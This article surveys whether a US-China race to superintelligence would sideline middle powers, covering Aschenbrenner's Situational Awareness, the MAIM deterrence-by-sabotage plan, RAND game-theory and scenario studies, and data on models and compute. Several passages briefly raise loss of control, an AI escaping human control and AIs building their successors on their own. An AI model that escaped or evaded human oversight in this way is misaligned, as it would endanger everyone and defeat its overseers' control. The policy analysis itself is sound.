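# Will a US-China race to superintelligence sideline middle powers? The strategists and their critics

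## The claim about middle powers and the state of the AI race

A middle power is a state with considerable economic, military or technological strength that is not a superpower. Common examples are Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Canada and India, although scholars of international relations have never agreed on a list. Some AI strategists gloomily predict that the United States and China will race to build machines far more capable than people, and that these states, like everyone else, will have to accept the result.

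Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all of them. AGI might lead quickly to superintelligence, because AI systems that can do AI research could help build better systems, which would do the research faster still. Writers call this rapid, self-reinforcing progress an intelligence explosion. A state that went through one well ahead of its rivals might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to impose its will on all others. The last term comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead to dominate the world.

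Two works have done the most to bring these ideas into debates about national strategy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the long essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, followed in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI models. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses "intelligence recursion" for an intelligence explosion and "strategic monopoly" for a decisive strategic advantage. RAND, a nonprofit research institute that does much of its work for the US government, has examined whether the first state to reach AGI would gain such an advantage.

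Aschenbrenner wants a victory led by the United States. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their plan multipolar; it relies on states deterring one another by the threat of sabotage, and they contrast it with "aggressive calls to seize strategic monopoly through superintelligence". Neither strategy proposes a "US-China duopoly", though readers often summarize them that way. The forecast that middle powers will be sidelined is likewise mostly an inference from the strategists' premises. If superintelligence lets its owner impose its will on everyone, and if only two states can build it in time, then it hardly matters what a third state wants. The inference requires both conditions. Nobody can test the first yet, but the present state of the industry is at least some evidence on the second.

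### What "sidelined" could mean

A government might have no say in whether superintelligence is built, how fast, with what safeguards and for what ends. It might depend on a superpower for access to AI, and so have to accept that superpower's prices and conditions or be cut off. Or it might be unable to resist coercion by a superpower with much better AI.

People who make the forecast tend to treat these as a single claim, but one could be true without the others. Canada could have excellent access to American models and no reason to fear an American attack, yet still have no say in whether an American company set off an intelligence explosion. France and India have nuclear weapons, which may make them hard to coerce, but either could end up renting nearly all of its advanced AI from abroad. Figures on models and computing power bear most directly on dependence. They bear on a state's say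 only to the extent that others listen to those who own the machines. They are weak evidence about domination, which depends heavily on what a superintelligence could do to a well-armed state.

### Who makes the leading models

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models of late 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute that gathers data on AI development, has the longest record of the gap between American and Chinese models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score. In a comparison of models up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

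Britain can claim a small part of that record. Epoch AI lists Google's Gemini models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, and Google DeepMind, which builds them, has its headquarters in London. But the parent company is American, so the UK listing probably reflects where the researchers work more than who makes the decisions.

The evidence for 2026 is more scattered. In April, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which had "all but erased" the American lead, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which is programming what users see on the screen. But in UK AISI and CAISI's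 *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), government testers found it significantly below the most recent frontier models at cyber tasks. A laboratory can catch up in one commercially useful skill and still be well behind in another, and the cyber result probably matters more for a contest between states.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound tiny. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. The state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of around 3% in October, "the lowest on record", in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

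However, a small gap in scores can correspond to a long lag in time. DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both came out in December 2025. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, about 5% below GPT-5.2's 152.0. But OpenAI's o3 had already reached 146.8 in April of that year, which puts DeepSeek's model more than seven months behind. The margins of error for DeepSeek-V3.2 and o3 overlap, so the true lag may have been shorter. The percentage gap also depends on where the scale's zero is set. Months are the better unit here because the strategists' arguments depend on how long a leader would have before its rival caught up.

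Two later estimates help bracket China's lag. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. This is only an indirect guide to China's position, though several leading Chinese laboratories do release open-weight models. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in late November that the Chinese lag might grow to as much as nine months. A lag of four to nine months seems a fair reading for the end of 2026. That lead, which would be trivial in most industries, becomes large only if AI progress turns self-reinforcing during those months.

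China also has more laboratories. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a "rotating cast of dozens" in China, any of which might produce the next Kimi K3. No middle power has anything comparable. The French company Mistral AI released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025. It scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, about level with an Anthropic model from the previous October and below what DeepSeek had scored in March. The example is old and concerns one model, but it shows a leading European developer behind both China and the United States.

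### How the world's compute is divided

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. It is easier to measure than talent or ideas, and it limits how many models a country can train and how many copies of them it can run at once. Researchers usually measure it in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of a single H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia.

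Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has the latest breakdown of AI compute by country, from October 2026. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined, which is more than China has. The American share is rising. The United States took 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research. China has a larger share of the world's chips by number, about 18%, but it relies more on weaker chips.

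The 18% that lies outside the two superpowers is little comfort to middle powers, because dozens of states share it. In an earlier survey of large clusters of AI chips, from May 2025, Epoch AI gave the United States about three-quarters of the total performance and China 15%. It described the role of Germany, Japan and France as marginal, although all three had been leaders in older kinds of supercomputing. A chip in Ireland or Japan may well belong to an American company, too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle run data centres in Europe and Asia, and Epoch AI estimates that the five together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

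The gap between the superpowers is just as plain at single sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. They used satellite images to count and measure the buildings' cooling units, calculated from these how much electrical power the computers inside could draw, and used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were installed. They estimated that the site holds about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. One 910C does roughly three-quarters of the work of an H100, so the site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s.

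That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000, but even at the top of that range Horinger would have only an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. China doesn't seem to have a much larger site elsewhere, since a broad search by Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a data page on the campus, projects that it will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still a small fraction of Colossus 2's current capacity.

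The national shares suggest that China has not made up for its small data centres by having many of them. In August, Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that China had three of the 60 largest AI data centres in operation or under construction.

One reason these figures may understate what Chinese companies can use is smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If a count missed all of these chips, it would need to be raised by half. That would increase a 10% share of world compute to about 15%, still leaving the United States several times ahead.

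The other reason is rented compute. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report of a South China Morning Post story, puts China's remote use of foreign data centres at the equivalent of 1 million H100s this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that is right, renting adds a lot to China's own compute, which Epoch's smuggling estimate implies was only about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. But a foreign government could order the rented compute switched off, so China is itself somewhat dependent on others for AI, as the forecast expects middle powers to be.

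The gap in chips is also unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 unless Huawei can get foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of the necessary memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, Epoch AI estimates that its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. These forecasts depend on export controls staying in place, and Washington could loosen them.

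"Duopoly" is therefore a fair description of who can build models near the frontier, since no third country comes close to China there. It describes compute poorly, because the United States has about seven times China's share, and China's share is much closer to the rest of the world's than to that of the United States. The position of the rest of the world also depends on how an analyst groups countries. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) group the United States with other democracies and write that these countries have "a narrow window to pull ahead". Under that grouping, many middle powers belong to the leading bloc, if only as junior members.

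Because the United States is so far ahead in compute, a government in Ottawa or Seoul has one main supplier of AI and a weaker alternative some months behind. Its access to the best AI depends largely on decisions by the US government and a few American companies. Under a true duopoly, such a government could play the two suppliers off against each other.

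## Two strategies for a race between superpowers

### Aschenbrenner's case for a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of four to nine months, too short to decide most arms races, could decide the race to superintelligence because he expects AI to greatly speed up military research. In *Situational Awareness*, he imagines a country with billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than any human, inventing new technology day and night. He expects them to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, as if armies had gone from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, to nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth aircraft and precision weapons a couple of years after that. Once robots could do factory work, the leading country could also build drones and missile interceptors in numbers no other country could match.

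Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, sensors and tank sights. None of these was miraculous, so he concludes that superintelligence wouldn't need to produce miracles either, and that a lead of one to three years in it could give as great a military advantage as the coalition had over Iraq.

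The analogy does show that better technology can overwhelm an army of equal size. But the coalition had spent years building those weapons and training crews to use them, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to threaten the invaders with. Aschenbrenner thinks even nuclear powers would be vulnerable, because superintelligence would find ways to locate hidden submarines and missile launchers, disable them before they could fire, and shoot down any missiles that were still launched. The leading country could then disarm a nuclear power without heavy losses. If he is right, the arsenals of Britain, France and India would no longer protect them from coercion.

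This is conjecture about weapons that don't exist, and Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow things down. He states flatly that a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, but says a lead of "mere months" could plausibly be decisive only if the intelligence explosion is rapid.

### Why he expects a close race and no treaty

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China was still in contention despite American export controls on chips, which many people assumed had ruled it out. China could already make chips with 7-nanometre technology, the generation Nvidia had used for its A100, and he thought that was good enough. By his estimate, Huawei's Ascend 910B was only two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip on performance per dollar. He expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and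 over the previous decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He thought American laboratories had better algorithms but guarded them so poorly that China could steal them. China could even steal the weights, or trained parameters, of a model able to do AI research and use them to start its own intelligence explosion.

Aschenbrenner's conclusion has held up better than his reasons for it. Chinese models are indeed only months behind American ones. But chips have held China back more than he expected, because Huawei's output is far below Nvidia's. Power did become a bottleneck in the United States, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a commentator's scorecard of his forecasts. The scorecard attributes China's progress to published papers and reverse engineering rather than theft of model weights. If that is right, securing the laboratories,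 which Aschenbrenner considers urgent, would protect less of the American lead than he hoped.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope of an early safety treaty between the United States and China "fanciful". Any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that a lag of a few months could be permanent. Each side would be tempted to start a secret crash programme and would suspect the other of having done so. He contrasts this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so that either would have gained very little by cheating and building some more. A world with no nuclear weapons would be far less stable, because the first state to build a few would gain a great deal. He thinks an agreement to hold back from superintelligence would be unstable for the same reason.

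He therefore wants the United States to win first and negotiate afterwards. A lead of about two years, unlike one of two months, would let it slow down at dangerous moments, perhaps delaying work by six months to make sure it could control its systems. Once it was clearly going to win, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and offer it a share of the peaceful benefits, in exchange for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence.

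### Two tiers of partners

In the plan, allies help build and keep that lead. In *IV. The Project*, the next chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily", a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He thinks the arrangement will be more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than outright nationalisation.

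Alongside this project he foresees an inner alliance of democracies that would develop superintelligence together. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their work on nuclear weapons, not to use them against each other, and not to use them against anyone else unless both consented. Britain would join because of Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea because of their role in the chip supply chain. NATO members and other close democratic allies would add industrial capacity.

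The United States would make a different offer to a much broader group of countries, including non-democracies. It would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them and promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them. In return, they would give up any superintelligence projects of their own, make safety commitments about the AI they deployed, and accept restrictions on uses with military potential. The precedents are the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology.

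Aschenbrenner does give other states a role. On the Quebec model, an inner ally would have a right of consent over how the alliance used its most powerful weapon, and he counts "helpful checks and balances" among the advantages of a joint effort. Members of the outer group would have access and a promise of safety, but no say over whether or how anyone built superintelligence. India, a nuclear-armed democracy outside NATO, could end up in either group, and he does not assign it to one.

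Even the inner allies would have little leverage to hold Washington to the bargain. Aschenbrenner wants the large computing clusters built in the United States, so the partners would depend on machines on American soil. The Quebec Agreement is a discouraging precedent. Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, the year after the first bombs, and Britain gave up its right of consent in 1948. The allies' talent, chips and factories are worth most before superintelligence exists. The research organisation Forethought sees the same weakness in proposals for middle powers to trade chips for access to frontier AI.

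### The record by December 2026

Little of the political forecast has come true so far. The leading American AI companies remain separate and compete fiercely. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found in May that they had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and no coalition of democracies had formed. The Genesis Mission, an executive order of November 2025, used the language of the Manhattan Project and put the Department of Energy's national laboratories to work on science with AI, but it did not combine the AI companies.

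In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate federal work on AI, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Despite its name, it is not the project that Aschenbrenner predicted. The name comes from Trump's attempt to rebrand AI as "super intelligence". The week before, Trump had said that AI companies had signed a voluntary accord under which they would in effect police themselves. The announcement did not specify the task force's powers, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

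The closest thing to the inner alliance is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains. In November the United States, India and eight other countries signed a declaration that makes protecting those supply chains a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Governments could perhaps build on it, but cooperating on supply chains is much less ambitious than agreeing to develop superintelligence together.

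The US has loosened its controls on chip exports, the opposite of what Aschenbrenner wanted. As *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* recounts, Washington scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted chip exports, in May 2025. In November it authorised 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips for companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, although Aschenbrenner had warned against building compute clusters in "dictatorships that offer easy money". In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200-class chips to China in return for a 25% levy.

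The forecasts could still come true, since the deadline for the government project runs to 2028. Aschenbrenner also expects Washington to seem inactive until it suddenly acts, as it did in March 2020, when the country shut down and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars within weeks. The scorecard's criticism that he predicted full nationalisation is a bit harsh, because he expected something closer to defence contracting. There has been some of that, including a $200 million Pentagon contract for Anthropic. The missing coalition is the more serious failure for middle powers. If the United States won the race without one, its allies would have neither the inner group's right of consent nor the outer group's guarantees.

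### Deterrence by sabotage

Aschenbrenner concedes in a footnote that states will have "a big incentive" to disable enemy superintelligence clusters before anyone gains a permanent lead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base their plan on that incentive.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that begins an intelligence recursion, or intelligence explosion, puts its rivals' survival at risk whether or not it keeps control of the result. If it succeeds and keeps control, it may be able to dominate them. If it loses control, the resulting AI may endanger everyone. Its rivals have no good reason to rely on its assurances, so they have a strong motive to stop the project before it finishes. They probably also have the means. Frontier AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that most laboratories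 have lax security and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A government that expects its rivals to wreck its bid for a strategic monopoly has much less reason to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and believe it is already taking shape.

They describe an escalation ladder that begins with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. They hope a state will notice its rivals' alarm on the lower rungs and back down. To keep anyone from mistaking a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war, they want governments to spell out the ladder in advance.

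They reject a Manhattan Project for AI for the same reason. The original was secret, and no enemy could have bombed it. A modern version would need a vast complex that satellites could easily see, and China would have strong reason to attack it or to speed up its own work. In their view, those who propose such a project assume that rivals will do nothing while the United States acquires the power to dictate to them. This is a strong objection to Aschenbrenner, who would make China an offer only once it was clearly losing, when it would be most tempted to sabotage the project. He does say that the project would have to defend its data centres against sabotage or attack. But if the defences looked likely to work, China would have a reason to strike before they were ready.

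The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being hit first. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on pre-emption, which they liken to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. They also argue that it doesn't need exact red lines, because a fleet of AIs building the next generation of AI on their own would be a clear enough warning. Critics doubt, among other things, that rivals would have time to respond. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the advice that they should.

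### What a six-month lead is worth

A rival might not be willing to wait, because a short head start could become a long lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider a recursion that speeds up AI research tenfold, so that a decade's progress takes a year. Suppose one state starts such a recursion six months before its rival can. During those six months, the rival makes half a year of ordinary progress and reaches the point where the leader began. The leader makes 6 × 10 = 60 months of progress, which puts it five years ahead at the old pace. If the rival then speeds up tenfold too, the gap stays at five years of ordinary progress while both continue at that rate.

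On the same assumption, China's present lag of four to nine months would become a gap of three to seven and a half years. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to reach superintelligence, and that this leaves time to disrupt it. But if a rival took three months to detect the recursion and agree on a response, the leader would gain another two and a half years of progress at the assumed pace.

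A six-month lead in AI is less frightening when compared with the coalition's lead in the Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner puts at 20 to 30 years. To turn six months into a lead that long, research would have to run at 40 to 60 times its normal speed. At ten times normal speed, the leader would need a head start of two to three years. This arithmetic leaves out the time a military needs to test, manufacture and learn to use whatever its AI designs. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge that industrial capacity limits how quickly a breakthrough becomes power.

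### What the deterrence plan leaves to other states

MAIM is one of three parts of *Superintelligence Strategy*. The second is nonproliferation, which is aimed at terrorists and rogue states. The United States and other governments would track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, and would stop the weights of dangerous models from leaking. The third is competitiveness, which treats AI chips as a basis of national power. If AI agents can do most work, a country's effective workforce depends on how good its AI is and how many chips it has to run it on, and a large, skilled population counts for less. That would be bad for a country like Germany or Japan, which has many engineers but a very small share of the world's compute.

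Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang pay little attention to middle powers. The only states in their diagrams are the United States and China. An appendix addresses nine questions about the strategy, none of them about allies or middle powers.

Even so, they don't recommend that two superpowers run the world. In a table of policy options, they favour a "multipolar regime with responsible states" on the question of whether states should share AI weights that could serve as weapons. Such a regime could include more than two states, but someone would have to decide which states count as responsible, most likely those that already have the weights. In the paper's conclusion, they go further and suggest that once tensions have eased, states could let an intelligence recursion go ahead slowly, under multilateral supervision and with negotiated sharing of the benefits. A middle power could reasonably hope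 for a seat in those negotiations, but the paper doesn't explain how it would get one, or what it could do if the superpowers settled matters between themselves.

Deterrence also involves countries other than the US and China. An AI that escaped human control would threaten Canada as much as China, and Hendrycks and Khoja accept that even a state's allies would be gravely concerned if it began a recursion. They suggest that Russia, with its weak AI programme, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. A state that cannot build frontier AI can therefore still affect the outcome if it can seriously damage those that can. That helps a hostile nuclear power more than it helps Canada or Japan, which would be unlikely to attack American data centres while relying on American protection. An ally would have to influence Washington by persuasion or by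 withholding something it needed.

Another of the plan's recommendations would leave allies with less to withhold. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang urge the United States to make advanced AI chips at home, because it relies on factories in Taiwan that a Chinese attack could shut down. This is a sensible precaution for the United States, but Taiwan's importance to the chip supply is one of the main reasons for other countries to care about its security, and each new American factory would weaken that reason a little.

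The limit on industrial capacity, by contrast, could help some middle powers. If a superpower needs factories to turn its AI's inventions into military strength, allies that are good at manufacturing, such as Germany, Japan and South Korea, have something to offer even after a breakthrough. Aschenbrenner wanted NATO in his alliance for the same reason. But he expects robot factories to multiply so quickly that the leader could out-produce everyone else within a decade, which would leave the allies only a few years to use their advantage.

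## RAND on whether the first state to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage

### Wonder weapons and slower shifts in power

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND treat a decisive advantage for the first state to reach AGI as a possibility, whereas Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks largely base their arguments on it. Mitre and Predd's February 2025 paper lists five security problems that AGI could cause. Mitre (2025) summarised the paper for a Senate subcommittee the following month in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. In two of the problems, AGI could change the balance of power between states, either suddenly through a "wonder weapon" or more slowly as armed forces adopt it.

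A wonder weapon is a capability that could decide a conflict as soon as one side has it. Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting holes in enemy cyber defences that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike". Cold War strategists called a first strike splendid if it left the enemy unable to hit back. Such a weapon would need little beyond the AI itself, so the advantage would go to the state that invented it, and a lead of a few months might be enough. The advantage might not last, because the enemy could repair its defences once it knew about the holes, so the leader would have a reason to strike early.

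In the slower shift, American, allied and rival forces all get access to AGI, and the balance changes as they adopt it at scale. AGI might make it easier to find submarines than to hide them, or make swarms of cheap drones more useful than a few precise missiles. An army with the best AI would still have to buy the drones, retrain its officers and give up older ways of fighting. In another RAND study, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that the US military might have to change important parts of how it operates to exploit AI. Inventors don't always win this kind of contest. Britain built the first tanks, but in 1940 Germany defeated the British and French armies with fewer tanks, because it used them better. A middle power that had invented nothing could still do well out of a slow shift if someone sold it the AI.

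RAND's scenario studies also leave the outcome open. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, July 2025) describes eight possible futures. In "The New '90s", a few actors develop AGI, the United States gains and other states trail. In "Cold War 2", development is more dispersed and strengthens America's rivals, China above all, so at least two camps share power. In "The Corked Bottle", several actors are developing AGI until a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt their work, which would presumably leave power spread much as it is now.

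*How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a forerunner of that study, gave other states a larger role. In one scenario, many governments fund a consortium with companies and universities and share its computing power. In another, the United States takes control of AI development with a few partners such as Britain, and countries that fail to keep up suffer economically. The experts consulted for the paper thought China very unlikely to make the big breakthroughs, but possibly better than the United States at building AI into its weapons and workplaces. The scenarios show that RAND's researchers could imagine AGI arriving without one state dominating the rest, though none of them is a forecast.

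### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Governments have to decide how fast to develop AGI before they know which future they are in. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use game theory to work out when a state would rationally hold back. They model the United States and China as two identical countries. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks.

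Exactly one country reaches AGI first and receives a payoff A. The other receives B, the benefit of adopting AGI that somebody else developed. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, less than half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control or a war between great powers.

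The table shows what one country can expect if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. These numbers are illustrative and are not RAND's.

| What the two countries do | One country's expected payoff | If c = 1 | If c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates and its rival doesn't | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 3 |
| Its rival accelerates and it doesn't | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3 | 1 |

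When c is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if the rival accelerates. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 5, although each would have got 6 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians devised at RAND in 1950.

When c is 3, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, getting 6 instead of 5. If it expects the rival to accelerate, it still does better by accelerating, getting 3 instead of 1. Slowing down is therefore rational only if each country expects the other to slow down and the danger is large enough, meaning that c is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone, before subtracting c. In the example, this gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2.

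If the winner gains a decisive advantage, as the strategists believe, and can impose its will on the loser, then A − B is enormous, and only an enormous danger would make restraint worthwhile. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the danger would be enormous, because a race for such a prize makes both great-power war and loss of control more likely. They call the race a trust dilemma, which closely resembles the game with c = 3.

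The result also depends heavily on the assumption that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country adds nothing to the danger by accelerating after its rival has. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong. If the second country's acceleration raised c by more than 2 in the example above, that country would do better to hold back even if its rival accelerated.

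In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Restraint is harder to sustain the closer AGI seems, and easier if the slower pace brings good returns in the meantime. Either country can also threaten to accelerate for good if the other accelerates, but the threat is useless unless the country making it can detect the other's acceleration. Abraham and colleagues therefore put great weight on verification.

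*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, is gloomier. In its basic game, the two superpowers end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Competition gets worse when Root adds repeated rounds, wonder weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds the growing risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation.

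Neither model includes third states, and Abraham and colleagues leave games with more than two players to future work. But a middle power is much like the country that receives B, since it adopts AGI that someone else developed. It would also suffer if c came about. The two players count only their own losses, so they could rationally take a risk that would look reckless if everyone's losses were counted.

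### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) regard the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage as a danger to the United States, whether or not the advantage is real. A state that expects such an advantage has a reason to neglect safety in order to win and, if it thinks it is losing, to attack before its rival reaches AGI.

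RAND's crisis exercises give some support to this worry. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses. People playing a game may be bolder than a real president and cabinet, but the same belief circulates in Washington.

Under AGI Rideout, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disable and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals develop them, rather than try to win the race or slow it. A state that is confident of surviving a rival's breakthrough has less to fear from coming second, and so less reason to race recklessly or strike first. A rival that expects its own attack to fail has less reason to launch one. In the prisoner's dilemma, resilience raises B. If B rose from 2 to 7 in the example with c = 1, the expected gain from accelerating alone would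 fall from 2 to 0.75, which is less than the cost, so mutual restraint would become stable.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another RAND essay, Mazarr adds a proposal that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and protect its infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come from "a thousand incremental steps", earlier in some fields than in others. New scientific ideas would need testing and new products would need factories, so no single moment would let one state dominate the rest. Mazarr concedes that leaders might feel much more tempted to attack if a sharp threshold did appear.

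*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) compares the competition to both a sprint and a marathon. Long-run success depends on a country's gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that loses the sprint could still come out ahead. Middle powers could pursue that kind of resilience without a frontier AI company.

RAND has no single position on these questions. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd call its research on the subject "fueled by debate and disagreement". The disagreement even extends to whether to accelerate. Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating could make the race more stable, in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), which RAND helped to commission.

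### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

Mueller and Mazarr also criticize MAIM, the plan for deterrence by sabotage. They published *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* in 2025 with Iskander Rehman, also of RAND. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney built on their objections in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Delaney works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

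Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that a state could tell when a rival's project had become dangerous enough to attack. Each side would watch the other obsessively, and a misreading could start a war. They call the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Wildeford and Delaney add that developers might put data centres underground or spread the work over many sites. Even a rival that could see the buildings might not know how capable the AI inside was. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say their plan would improve visibility through measures such as data-centre inspections and checks on chip locations.

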